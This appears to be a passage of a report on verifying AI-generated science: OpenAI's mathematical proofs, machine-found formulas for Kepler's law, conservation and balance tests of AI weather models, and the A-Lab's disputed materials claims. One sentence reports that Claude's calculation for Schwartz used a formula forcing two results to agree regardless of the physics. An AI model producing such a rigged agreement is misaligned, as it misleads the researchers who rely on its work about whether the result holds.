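Other mathematicians began building on the August results within weeks. Such work can support a theorem even if no one rereads its proof. How much support it gives depends on how the new result relates to the old one, and this relationship varies considerably across the examples that Sienicki and Sienicki collected.

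The most direct support is a stronger theorem. Chapter 7 concerns the closest vector problem, which is finding the lattice point nearest to a given target. OpenAI claims that even an approximate answer is hard to compute if it must lie within *n*^(1/400) times the smallest possible distance, where *n* is the dimension. Song proved hardness for factors up to nearly *n*^(1/8). For *n* of one million, those factors are about 1.04 and 5.6. A method that could guarantee the tighter factor would also guarantee the looser one, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's, provided that the definitions and background assumptions match. It does not imply that OpenAI's argument is sound. Song's proof also needs checking, and if it borrowed a step from OpenAI's, an error in that step could invalidate both.

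Reusing a method is a less direct check. Chapter 3 constructs a group that is not sofic. A group is an algebraic structure that describes how operations such as rotations combine, and it is not sofic if finite structures cannot approximate it in a certain way. Francesco Fournier-Facio used the same criterion to produce a different kind of example, and Gabor Kun and Andreas Thom examined the mechanism and extended it to more groups. People who apply a method to new problems have a good chance of noticing if it is broken, but they test only the parts they need, so an error in a part specific to OpenAI's example could go unnoticed.

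An independent counterexample can refute a conjecture without confirming all of the original theorem. Connes's rigidity conjecture holds that certain groups are uniquely determined by their von Neumann algebras, which are algebras of infinite matrices built from the groups. Zhou, working separately at the same time, found two different groups with the same algebra, and one such pair is enough to refute the conjecture. OpenAI claims an infinite family of such groups, which Zhou's pair does not confirm. Zhou also had help from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, so the two proofs are less independent than two human ones would be.

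The later work on Ehrhart's conjecture does not support the disputed steps. Liu studied which shapes reach the maximum volume, while OpenAI's theorem is about what that maximum is, so Liu's result could be correct even if the compressed arguments in Chapter 8 have a gap. Entries in the reference site MathWorld are even weaker evidence, since an editor can list a theorem without checking its proof.

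### What the reading required

Specialists in two of the fields have commented publicly, and their main complaint was about credit. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote, which OpenAI had presented as its own. Fournier-Facio, at Cambridge, found that the key step in the non-sofic result combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". OpenAI has since changed its claim that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. In the article, none of the three disputes the theorems, and Fournier-Facio and Thom later built on one of them.

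A mathematician from another field could have done some of the reading in both cases. Looking up a cited theorem, testing whether an inequality survives a change of scale, recalculating a constant and comparing a formula with the typeset page all require care and general training. The specialist mostly contributed knowledge of what is false or not yet proved, such as that a "standard" fact appears nowhere in the literature. Telling minor from major revisions also took specialist knowledge, because a referee has to know how such gaps usually get repaired. Only a limited number of experts could understand one answer in First Proof's June round, on von Neumann algebras. A referee estimated that one of them would need two days to a week to rewrite it.

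All of First Proof's referees were experts in the field of the question they graded, so the project did not test how well readers with only interactional expertise would do. Expert refereeing is also labour-intensive. The organisers needed several rounds of invitations to find 30 referees for ten questions, and at two reports each, the 722 preprints that OpenAI released in October would need 1,444 reports.

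The August results had no such panel. Chapter 5, on the difficulty of computing a quantity called the permanent, has three reports, and six other chapters have two each. Chapters 4, 6 and 9 have one each, and the only report on Chapter 6 appears to be the one in which Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew their objection.

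## Dimensional analysis and background theory: machine-found formulas for Kepler's third law

A school pupil can reject some wrong formulas in a minute by checking their units, whereas refereeing a proof can take an expert days. Such checks are useful for formulas that programs extract from data, because many formulas can fit the same measurements. Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's orbital period to its distance from its star, is a good test case because physicists know the right formula and researchers have used several programs to try to recover it.

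### Checking the units

The law is

*P* = 2π√(*a*³/(*G*(*M* + *m*)))

where *P* is the orbital period, *M* and *m* are the masses of the two bodies, and *G* is the gravitational constant. For a circular orbit, *a* is the distance between the bodies, and for an elliptical one it is half the longest diameter. In metres, kilograms and seconds, the units work out like this:

- *a*³ is in m³
- *G* is in m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²
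- *G*(*M* + *m*) is in m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻² × kg = m³ s⁻²
- *a*³/(*G*(*M* + *m*)) is in m³ ÷ m³ s⁻² = s²
- the square root is in s, and so is *P*

If a program returned *a*² instead of *a*³, the fraction would be in s²/m and its square root in seconds per square root of a metre, which is not a unit of time, so the formula would fail the dimensional check. If the program left out the 2π, the units would still be right, because 2π is a pure number, but the formula would give Earth a year of 58 days.

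Software checks dimensions perfectly once somebody has labelled every quantity, but the labels can hide mistakes. The distance between two stars and the distance from one star to their centre of mass are both in metres, yet using the second in place of the first in Kepler's third law makes the calculated period of an equal-mass pair 2.8 times too short.

Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021), who introduced the formula-finding program *AI Descartes*, point out a larger loophole in unit checks. If a formula's constants may have their own units, a unit check gives "essentially no information". Both *h*₁*m*₁*m*₂/*r*² and *h*₂*m*₁/*m*₂ + *h*₃*m*₂*r* pass as formulas for the force between two masses, given suitable units for the constants *h*. If the constants must be pure numbers, no combination of masses and distances passes, not even the right one, because force involves time and masses and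 distances do not. So somebody has to know that the formula needs the gravitational constant *G*.

The Buckingham π theorem, published by Edgar Buckingham in 1914, states that a law relating *n* quantities built from *k* independent base units is equivalent to a relation among *n* − *k* pure numbers. Kepler's law relates five quantities (*P*, *a*, *G*, *M* and *m*) built from three base units, which leaves two pure numbers, such as *GMP*²/*a*³ and *m*/*M*. Any formula with correct units must therefore have the form *GMP*²/*a*³ = *f*(*m*/*M*), and the units put no constraint on the function *f*. The true function is 4π²/(1 + *m*/*M*). A missing 2π and a neglected planet mass are both errors in *f*, so a unit check cannot detect them. The theorem also assumes that the list of quantities is complete.

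### Limiting cases, symmetry and rough size

A limiting case is an extreme or special situation in which the answer is known or easy to work out. If the planet's mass is negligible, the law reduces to *P* = 2π√(*a*³/(*GM*)). This formula overestimates the period by a factor of √(1 + *m*/*M*). Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so its period comes out 0.05% too long, or two days in nearly twelve years. Such an error is too small to show up in a rough fit to planetary data. For two stars of equal mass, the factor is √2, so the period comes out 41% too long.

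A checker can derive the equal-mass answer without the formula. Each star circles the midpoint at a distance of *a*/2, so *GM*²/*a*² = *M*(*a*/2)*ω*², where *ω* is 2π/*P*. This gives *ω*² = 2*GM*/*a*³, but the simplified formula lacks the 2. A checker who tests only the limit of a very light planet will miss this error.

A symmetry check tests whether a formula gives the same result after a change that should make no difference. Swapping the names of the two stars cannot affect their period, so a formula that makes the period proportional to *M* − *m* must be wrong. An order-of-magnitude check compares the answer with a rough estimate of its size.

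| Check | Catches | Misses | What the checker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | *a*² for *a*³; a forgotten *G* | A missing 2π; *M* − *m* for *M* + *m*; the wrong distance | The units of every quantity |
| Limiting case | A neglected second mass, if the case is equal masses | Errors that vanish in the chosen case | A case with a known answer |
| Symmetry | *M* − *m* or *M* + 2*m* for *M* + *m* | Errors that affect both bodies alike, such as a missing 2π | Which changes should make no difference |
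| Order of magnitude | Masses in grams, which make Earth's year under 12 days | A factor such as √2 | Roughly how big the answer should be |

A wrong formula can pass most of these checks. Suppose a program replaces *M* + *m* with √(*M*² + *m*²). The units are still right, the two bodies are still interchangeable, and the period is right for a light planet and about the right size otherwise. Only the equal-mass case exposes the error, because the period comes out 19% too long. With some ingenuity, one could build a wrong formula that passes that case too, which is a reason to test a formula against the whole theory.

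### AI-Descartes: fit the data, then consult the theory

AI-Descartes, published in *Nature Communications* in 2023, works in two stages. A symbolic regression program, which searches for both the form of a formula and its constants, combines the variables with +, −, ×, ÷ and √ and returns several formulas that fit the data. A theorem prover, KeYmaera X, then tests whether each formula follows from axioms written by people, much as Lean's kernel checks a mathematical proof.

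The axioms for Kepler's law come from Newtonian mechanics. Gravity holds each body on its circle, so *Gm*₁*m*₂/*d*² = *m*₂*d*₂*ω*², where *d* is the distance between the bodies and *d*₂ is the second body's distance from the centre of mass. By the definition of the centre of mass, *d*₂ = *dm*₁/(*m*₁ + *m*₂). Substituting gives *G*(*m*₁ + *m*₂) = *d*³*ω*², which is Kepler's law. These axioms describe only circular orbits, so a proof from them leaves out the elliptical orbits that the law also covers.

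From data on the solar system's eight planets, the program produced √(0.1319*d*³), with the period in thousands of days and the distance in astronomical units (the distance from Earth to the Sun). The formula matches the data to within 0.7% and gives Earth a year of 363 days. Its error is roughly ten times the effect of Jupiter's mass on the planet's period, so this fit could not have detected that effect. The formula has no variable for the mass of the planet or the Sun. The constant 0.1319 combines *G*, 4π² and the Sun's mass. For a planet orbiting the small star TRAPPIST-1, the formula predicts a period of 10 hours, but the measured period is 36 hours.

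Cornelio and colleagues exposed this weakness by extending the range of each variable tenfold beyond the data and comparing the formula with the theory. The error grew when they varied either mass, which showed that the formula was incomplete. The comparison was even more useful for a candidate fitted to 20 planets, some of them around other stars. That formula matched every planet to within about 16%, but it was off by a factor of more than 550 for other combinations of mass and distance within the same ranges.

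Binary stars, in which both masses matter, gave the best result. The table shows three candidate formulas, with the period in years and masses in multiples of the Sun's, and gives each formula's largest error on the stars in the data.

| Candidate | Error against the measurements | Error against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(*d*²*m*₁²) + 1/(*dm*₂²) − *m*₁³*m*₂² + √(0.4787*d*³/*m*₂ + *d*²*m*₂²) | 0.15% | 0.50% |
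| (√*d*³ + *m*₁³*m*₂/√*d*)/√(*m*₁ + *m*₂) | 0.31% | 0.31% |
| √(*d*³/(0.9967*m*₁ + *m*₂)) | 0.53% | 0.08% |

Formulas that fitted the measurements better were further from the theory. Checking a limiting case would also have eliminated the best-fitting formula. The heaviest pair in the data are 131 astronomical units apart, and if they were 10 apart, that formula would give them a period of −86 years.

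The bottom candidate is almost Kepler's law, and Cornelio and colleagues say they rediscovered the law, but none of the program's candidates for it could be derived from the axioms. The fit has 0.9967 where the theory has 1, and a person has to judge that measurement noise explains the difference. Symmetry supports that judgement, since nothing distinguishes one star from the other.

The prover also depends on the axioms people give it. The paper's printed axioms set π to 3.14, which makes every period 0.05% too short, about the same error as neglecting Jupiter's mass would cause. This error hardly matters beside fits that are off by 0.5%, but no proof from those axioms could reveal it.

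### AI-Hilbert: data and theory together

Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*, describe a program that uses the theory during the search, looking for a polynomial equation that fits the data and also follows from the axioms. Along with the formula, it returns a multiplier for each axiom, and the axioms times their multipliers must add up to the formula. For example, *x*² − *ay*² = 0 and *by* − *z* = 0 together imply *b*²*x*² − *az*² = 0, because *b*²(*x*² − *ay*²) + *a*(*by* + *z*)(*by* − *z*) equals *b*²*x*² − *az*². Anyone who knows school algebra can check the multipliers this way, whereas KeYmaera X reports only whether a proof succeeded.

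In one experiment they gave AI-Hilbert the five correct axioms for Kepler's law and a false one, an AI-Descartes formula that ignores the planet's mass. They allowed it to use at most five of the six and supplied measurements of four binary stars. The program dropped the false axiom and returned

*m*₁*m*₂*Gp*² = *m*₁*d*₁*d*₂² + *m*₂*d*₁²*d*₂ + 2*m*₂*d*₁*d*₂²

This is Kepler's law, though few people would recognise it before simplifying it with *m*₁*d*₁ = *m*₂*d*₂. It has no 2π because Cory-Wright and colleagues kept π out of the algebra by letting *p* stand for the period divided by 2π, then put the factor back afterwards. The certificate therefore does not cover 2π, the one factor that a unit check also misses. The experiment was also easier than real research because the limit of five axioms revealed that at least one of those supplied was superfluous or wrong.

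AI-Hilbert was also tested with correct axioms removed, to see how much data could replace them. With noise-free simulated measurements, it needed 46 data points to recover the law when only the centre-of-mass axiom was missing, and 71 when all five were missing. With fewer points it returned wrong formulas that still fitted the data almost perfectly, with a total error below 0.00001.

### Language models as the source of formulas

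Newer systems have a language model propose the formulas. In *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026), the model writes each candidate as a short Python function with its constants left open, and the system takes the highest-scoring equation as the law. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes the same rule, applied after up to 1,000 rounds of proposals from models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the score mostly measures fit, this rule would choose the binary-star formula that gives negative periods.

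Kepler's law is a poor test of language models because it appears in their training data. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) makes this objection to benchmarks of famous equations and uses 128 less familiar problems from physics, biology, chemistry and materials science. In *Finetuning Large Language Model as an Effective Symbolic Regressor*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than 148,000 equations. They report that it was the first language model to beat traditional numerical methods on both precision and the form of the equation, but they ran the comparison themselves. A good fit is also not enough to choose a formula, because many expressions may fit a small or noisy dataset equally well while only a few agree with the relevant theory. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes this point and presents AI-Descartes and AI-Hilbert as examples of the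 reasoning that future systems will need.

A model's training data also affects how strongly agreement with theory supports its formula. AI-Descartes's regression program used only numerical data, so Newton's mechanics provided independent evidence for its formula when the two came close to matching. A language model trained on text about Newton's mechanics may propose a formula because the theory implies it. In that case, agreement with the theory is expected, and new measurements are a more informative check.

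### When a formula and the theory disagree

A theory can be consistent and still wrong. Cornelio and colleagues tested formulas for time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, against two sets of axioms. One set held the speed of light constant, as Einstein did, and the other assumed that light picks up speed from its source, as a thrown ball does. They used KeYmaera X to confirm that the second set contains no contradiction, but that set predicts no time dilation. Formulas fitted to measurements from very precise atomic clocks ruled it out. A checker who had trusted those axioms would have rejected the better formulas.

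*AI Noether* (Srivastava, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes a program for such conflicts, which looks for an extra axiom that would explain a formula the existing axioms cannot. When the law of gravity was removed from the Kepler axioms, the program worked it out from Kepler's law and the other four axioms. It recovered each of the five axioms when only that one was missing, but succeeded in only five of ten cases when two or three were. An axiom it proposes is enough to explain the formula but may not be true. When the axiom linking frequency and period was removed, it proposed both the correct *ωp* = 1 and *ωp* = −1, which would make either the frequency or the period negative. The program also assumes that the formula is right, which a person has to establish first.

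The division of work is fairly clear for formulas like these. Software can check units, evaluate a limit and test whether a formula follows from axioms, but people have to label the quantities, choose the limits and decide which theory to trust. In another test of AI-Descartes, on gas molecules sticking to a surface, the best-fitting of seven formulas predicted a substantial amount of gas on the surface at zero pressure. A chemist would know to check that limit, and would also know that some popular formulas in the field break other limits but remain useful.

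Much of this checking takes less skill than finding the formula. Kepler spent four years on the data before he reached his law, but a physics student can check its units, limits and derivation in an afternoon. The student has a theory that Kepler lacked and that physicists have tested for centuries. Cornelio and colleagues concede in their later review of verification that AI-Descartes and AI-Hilbert work only on specific kinds of problem in the physical sciences.

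It is harder to decide whether a conflict with theory is a discovery, because a measurement error, a missing axiom and a false axiom can all produce the same mismatch. The most widely accepted models of the Big Bang predict three times as much lithium as astronomers observe, which Srivastava and colleagues cite as an unresolved case. A checker who treated either the models or the observations as settled could reject the right formula.

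## Conservation laws and physical balance: AI weather forecasts

AI weather models are neural networks, so a checker cannot compare them with theory directly, as with a one-line formula like Kepler's law. Most of them learned to forecast from ERA5, a record of past global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining observations with a physics-based simulation. The network takes in the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state some hours later, typically six, and uses that prediction as its next starting point. Conventional models instead solve the equations of fluid motion, which takes thousands of times as much computing. Most AI models contain no physical equations, but the air they describe still has to obey physics, so people can test the forecasts against physical laws without understanding the network.

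### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers usually score a forecast by squaring its error at each point on the globe and averaging. Suppose a storm that lowers the air pressure by 30 hectopascals (hPa) is equally likely to hit town A or town B. A forecaster who puts the storm at A is right half the time. The other half, the forecast is off by 30 hPa in both towns and the squared errors add up to 1,800, so the expected total is 900. A forecaster who predicts a drop of 15 hPa in both towns always has a total squared error of 15² + 15² = 450. The second forecast has half the expected error, although it describes weather that cannot happen.

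A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalised twice, once for the miss and once for the false alarm. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Training a network to minimise average error therefore makes it blur whatever it cannot predict. Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, gives an example from Huawei's AI model, Pangu-Weather. In July 2023 Typhoon Doksuri deepened to 944 hPa (the lower the pressure, the stronger the storm). Five and a half days ahead, ECMWF's physics model had forecast 957 hPa, while Pangu-Weather had forecast a much weaker storm of 986 hPa. Yet over six months of forecasts three to ten days ahead, Pangu-Weather had a slightly lower average error than the physics model. Bonavita attributes at least part of that advantage to blurring. He works at ECMWF, which has a stake in the comparison because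 it runs the physics model, but the double penalty is well established.

### Four kinds of test

The total mass of dry air should stay constant during a forecast. Software tests this by dividing surface pressure by gravity to get the mass of air above each point, subtracting the water vapour, summing over the globe and checking the total for a trend. Water and energy are harder to check, because evaporation, rain, sunlight and heat lost to space all change the totals. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a model's trends in water and energy with ERA5's over the same days. *WIND* (2026) points out that ERA5 does not strictly conserve mass and energy, because fitting the simulation to observations disturbs the totals. So a model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would fail a strict conservation test.

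**Balance between wind and pressure.** Away from the equator, the Earth's rotation deflects moving air until it blows along the lines of equal pressure rather than across them. Forecasters usually map the height of a surface of constant pressure, such as 500 hPa, which is roughly 5.5 km up. If the surface slopes by Δ*Z* over a distance Δ*y*, the balanced, or geostrophic, wind is

*V* = (*g*/*f*) × Δ*Z*/Δ*y*

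where *g* is gravity and *f* measures the effect of rotation, which is zero at the equator and about 10⁻⁴ per second at mid-latitudes. For a height difference of 60 m over 500 km, *V* is (9.8/0.0001) × (60/500,000), or about 12 m/s. If a forecast has this slope across a wide region and a wind of 30 m/s, its wind and pressure do not belong together. A similar rule, hydrostatic balance, links the thickness of a layer of air to its temperature.

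Software can split the forecast winds into waves of different lengths and compare the energy at each length with the energy in the ERA5 reanalysis. A blurred forecast loses energy in the short waves first.

A kinetic-energy test can detect when a forecast has averaged different possible atmospheres, an error that tests of total mass and wind-pressure balance miss. The average of two possible atmospheres has the right total mass, and its wind still balances its pressure, because both relations are simple sums. Kinetic energy depends on the square of the wind speed, so averaging a 10 m/s westerly and a 10 m/s easterly leaves no wind and no kinetic energy. A total-energy test would barely detect the loss, because a kilogram of air at −23°C holds about 250,000 joules of heat and a 20 m/s wind adds only 200.

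**Growth of small disturbances.** In physics-based simulations, a tiny change to the starting state grows very quickly in storm clouds and then spreads to larger scales, making the forecast useless after about two weeks. To test a model for this butterfly effect, researchers start it several times from almost identical states and measure how fast the forecasts diverge.

### The first tests, on Pangu-Weather

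Bonavita found that Pangu-Weather's forecasts had too little energy at wavelengths below about 500 to 700 km, although its grid points are at most 28 km apart. Its winds were also closer to geostrophic balance than ERA5's, and increasingly so as the forecast went on. This matters because the unbalanced part of the wind makes air converge and rise, which produces cloud and rain. Vertical motion in Pangu-Weather was about 40% weaker than in a physics simulation of the same nominal resolution. Bonavita based the balance and vertical-motion figures on only a few days in September 2023, so the exact percentages may not hold in general.

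In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) put the same model through four textbook experiments with known outcomes. In one, they started from an average winter and lowered the 500 hPa surface by 100 m over part of the North Pacific, without adding wind to match. After an hour, air was flowing towards the low at about 5 m/s. After three hours, it had reached 10 m/s and was turning to the right. After six, it blew almost along the lines of equal height, and the low's depth had shrunk to 58 m. This matches the adjustment expected from theory, although the starting state did not resemble the model's training data. At the equator, the wind turned more slowly, as it should.

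In another experiment, Hakim and Masanam found that a weak low in the tropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane only if it began more than about 5 hPa deep, and that it died out when they removed the moisture. They had expected a local disturbance to cause changes all over the globe at once, since nothing in the training prevented that, but the effects spread at realistic speeds. They judged the results against published work without running a physics model for comparison, so they could have missed a response of the wrong size.

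In a third study of Pangu-Weather, *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) reached the opposite conclusion for much smaller disturbances. They started the model five times from states that differed by a thousandth of the uncertainty in today's weather analyses. Over three days, the energy of the differences grew by a factor of 3.1. In ICON, a German physics model, that energy ended up roughly 100,000 times larger than in Pangu-Weather. Taken at face value, Pangu-Weather's result would mean that better observations could extend forecasts indefinitely. When the starting states differed by the full present-day uncertainty, Pangu-Weather behaved much like ICON.

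The studies are compatible. ERA5 is not accurate enough to show how a tiny disturbance grows, so a network trained on it can learn only about disturbances of the size that ERA5 contains. The butterfly test also cannot be checked against observations, because nobody can rerun the real weather, so Selz and Craig had to treat ICON as the truth. Their most detailed ICON runs took 1.3 million hours of processor time, compared with 16 hours for each Pangu-Weather experiment.

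### What newer tests found

Kasteleyn and colleagues applied nine measures to ten-day forecasts started on each day of 2020. The table gives five of these measures at day ten. Drift in dry air is relative to the model's own starting value, while drift in water and energy is relative to ERA5's trend.

| | ECMWF physics model | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
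| Dry air, drift per day | +0.0003% | +0.0023% | −0.0031% | −0.0001% | no data |
| Water, drift per day | −0.10% | −0.27% | +0.18% | +0.02% | no data |
| Total energy, drift per day | −0.010% | −0.018% | −0.002% | +0.003% | no data |
| Wavelength below which over half the energy is missing | 112 km | 505 km | 1,127 km | 315 km | 3,128 km |
| Departure from wind–pressure balance, beyond ERA5's | +0.2 m/s | +1.8 m/s | +2.1 m/s | −0.5 m/s | +28.8 m/s |

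GraphCast, from Google, has the smallest energy drift in the table, smaller than the physics model's, but it loses most of its detail below 1,100 km. This agrees with the calculation above, in which kinetic energy is a tiny part of the total. The physics model also loses water and energy, which Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute to its designers' focus on accuracy over days rather than on long-term budgets.

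NeuralGCM is a hybrid model that solves the fluid equations conventionally and uses a neural network only for processes such as clouds and rain. It kept all the detail it could represent, down to its shortest wavelength of 315 km. But Kasteleyn and colleagues calculated its air mass using surface pressure from ERA5, so its near-perfect score for dry air partly reflects ERA5's data.

FuXi's imbalance of nearly 29 m/s is as large as the wind speed in a storm. Kasteleyn and colleagues interpret it as a growing mismatch between wind and pressure. They also suspect that FuXi's fine-scale winds contain artificial noise. If its height field is noisy too, that noise could explain much of the imbalance, because an error of only 5 m in the height difference between points 50 km apart changes the balanced wind by about 10 m/s.

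Blurring may be a simpler explanation for most of the excess balance that Bonavita found in Pangu-Weather's winds. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) compares GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and ArchesWeather with ERA5. All three models were closer to balance than ERA5 at most heights, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed ERA5 to match each model's blur. The study did not include Pangu-Weather. Not every model blurs. According to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), most models trained on squared error lose kinetic energy over time, whereas FourCastNet 3, which has a different training objective, gains it.

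In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig tested Pangu-Weather and five newer models for six signs of the effect, including fast early error growth, error growth where it is raining, and a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast. No model showed all six, and some, including Aurora, showed none. GraphCast came closest, with fast early error growth and a limit of about 15 days, compared with 12 or 13 for the physics-based model ICON.

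A checker who measured only the growth rate and the limit might have accepted GraphCast, but its differences appeared as noise spread evenly over the map instead of clustering where it rained. When Selz and Craig ran the model on an ordinary processor rather than a graphics chip, the differences shrank by a factor of about five. The same switch made the fast growth disappear in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM. This is probably because the models use lower numerical precision on graphics chips, and the rounding errors are larger than the disturbances under test.

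Selz and Craig report that weather services now use AI models widely, and *AICON* (2026) describes one in operational use. The tests above mostly cover published versions of research models, so a weather service would need to repeat them on its own model. The versions of GraphCast and Aurora that Selz and Craig ran are the closest to operational conditions, since their developers had adjusted them with ECMWF's operational data. Selz and Craig see no sign that failing the butterfly test harms everyday forecasts, because present-day uncertainty in the starting state has a much larger effect than tiny disturbances. They think the failure might matter in rare situations, such as heavy thunderstorms over North America.

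### Building the law into the model

If a model does not conserve mass or energy, its developers can force it to. Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, trained two versions of FuXi, one with corrections after each six-hour step and one without. The corrections adjust the water in the air to keep the mass of dry air constant, then the rainfall to balance the water budget, and then the temperature to balance the energy budget. Each correction multiplies the quantity it adjusts by the same factor everywhere, except that the water correction applies only to the lower atmosphere.

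After the correction, the global totals are more or less guaranteed to be right, so a conservation test can show only that the correction code works, which is how Sha and colleagues describe their own test. The model could still create energy in one storm and destroy it in another, or lose heat over the Pacific and have the correction warm the whole globe to compensate. Claude's calculation for Schwartz had a similar flaw because it used a formula that made two results agree regardless of the physics.

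A softer method penalizes the model during training for breaking the conservation law. The model can still fail a test of that law, but a pass is weaker evidence than it would be for a model never trained on the law.

Sha and colleagues compared the original and corrected versions of FuXi with ERA5 data from 2020 and 2021, which they had kept out of the training. They report that the corrected version forecast better, especially at longer range and for rain, because it predicted light drizzle less often. The corrections guaranteed the conserved totals but not this improvement, so the improvement is better evidence for the corrected model. Similarly, NeuralGCM's good energy and balance scores owe much to its built-in equations, but those equations did not determine the result of the butterfly test, so its failure there is informative.

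### Physically possible and still wrong

A forecast can pass every physical test in the table and still put a storm in the wrong place. Suppose a forecaster issued the real weather of the first ten days of October 1995 as the forecast for the same days in 2026. Its mass and energy budgets would balance, its winds would match its pressure, and its short waves would have the right energy. The forecast would still be useless, and only comparison with the actual weather would show it. Conversely, Sha and colleagues point out that a forecast that breaks a conservation law may still be accurate. Error scores and physical tests largely miss different faults, so it is worth using both.

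Kasteleyn and colleagues have made their software public, so anyone who can run a program can produce the numbers. But they first had to make several choices that required knowledge of meteorology. They left out the region within 10° of the equator, where geostrophic balance breaks down, and Bonavita left out the region within 20°. At 10°, the slope from the earlier example, 60 m over 500 km, would imply a wind of 46 m/s instead of 12 m/s, and software that applied the geostrophic formula there would report large errors even in a good forecast.

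A correct forecast should also show some imbalance, since real air departs from balance wherever it speeds up, slows down or turns sharply. Around a low with a radius of 500 km, the same slope gives a wind of about 10 m/s rather than 12, because some of the pressure force goes into bending the air's path. Air entering a jet stream accelerates, and air near a front rises. A mismatch of 5 m/s could be an error in the middle of a calm high and correct at a front, so someone has to look at where on the weather map it occurs. In *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026), researchers tested Bris, a high-resolution regional model, against this curved-flow balance and three other relations. They caution that even the four together are not a complete check of physical consistency.

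The choice of reference can also change which model scores better. When Kasteleyn and colleagues compared all the models with ERA5, Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM seemed to capture how temperature falls with height better than ECMWF's physics model. When they instead compared the physics model with the analysis it had started from, it did better than the AI models. All the models also matched hydrostatic balance more closely than ERA5 did. Kasteleyn and colleagues take this as a sign of smoothing, but they also note that most of ERA5's imbalance comes from how its makers processed the data, so being closer to balance than ERA5 is not always a fault.

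The size of an acceptable error depends on the use. GraphCast loses dry air equivalent to about 0.3 hPa of surface pressure over ten days, which hardly matters for a forecast. In a climate simulation, the same rate of loss over ten years would remove 11% of the atmosphere.

Bonavita, Hakim and Masanam, and Selz and Craig were able to test AI models they had not built. They needed to know how the atmosphere behaves and what a physics model would have done. Selz and Craig also needed to know something about computer hardware, because otherwise they might have mistaken rounding errors for weather.

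## Independent experiment: the A-Lab's claimed new materials

To check a computer's prediction of a new compound, somebody has to make it and then identify what they have made, whereas a weather forecast can be checked within days without a planned test. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, appeared to have automated both steps. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, in 17 days. Chemists at Princeton and University College London reviewed the measurements and concluded that the team had not shown a single new material. They accepted that the robots had mixed and heated the powders, but disagreed with the team's identification of the products.

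### From prediction to powder

In the corrected version of their article, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski and colleagues describe how they chose their targets. They took them from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals, and chose compounds missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of crystals that people have made. Each target also had to be calculated, using quantum mechanics, to be stable or very nearly so, meaning that no mixture of other compounds with the same atoms should have a much lower energy. Of 432 candidates, 146 were expected to survive in air, and the researchers picked targets from these whose ingredients were easy to get.

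For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published recipes proposed up to five ways to make it, based on similar known compounds. A second model suggested the heating temperature. Robot arms weighed and mixed the ingredients, heated them for four hours, ground the product and put it in an X-ray diffractometer for eight minutes. Software then identified the compounds in the powder and estimated the share of each. If the target made up more than half of the powder, the A-Lab stopped working on it. Otherwise, another program used the reactions seen so far to propose a new recipe. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, and 30% of them produced their targets, according to its own analysis.

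The A-Lab used that reading both to decide when to stop and as evidence that the compound existed. If the software mistook a known compound for the target, the A-Lab would stop when it should have continued.

### What a diffraction pattern can show

X-rays scatter off electrons. When they hit a crystal, the reflections from successive layers of atoms reinforce one another at angles where

λ = 2*d* sin θ

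with λ the wavelength and *d* the distance between layers. Instruments record 2θ, the angle between the incoming and outgoing beams. A powder contains tiny crystals facing every way, so a scan across the angles gives a series of peaks. A chemist compares their positions and heights with those calculated for a candidate structure.

One of the targets, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how this can reveal where the atoms sit. In the predicted crystal, nickel atoms occupy the corners of a cube and magnesium atoms the centres of its faces, with oxygen in between. The crystal could also have compositional disorder, with magnesium and nickel scattered at random over the same positions. Such disorder is common because atoms of similar size and charge can easily take each other's places.

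The cube's edge is 4.203 Å long (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). With the usual laboratory X-ray wavelength of 1.541 Å, layers one edge apart reflect in step at a 2θ of 21.1°. Another layer lies halfway between each pair, and its reflection is half a wavelength out of step. In the ordered crystal, layers whose metal atoms are half nickel and half magnesium alternate with layers whose metal atoms are all magnesium. Nickel has 28 electrons and magnesium 12, so the layers containing nickel reflect more strongly, and the two reflections cancel only partly and leave a peak at 21.1°. In the disordered crystal, the metal atoms in every layer are on average one-quarter nickel, so the reflections cancel completely and there is no peak.

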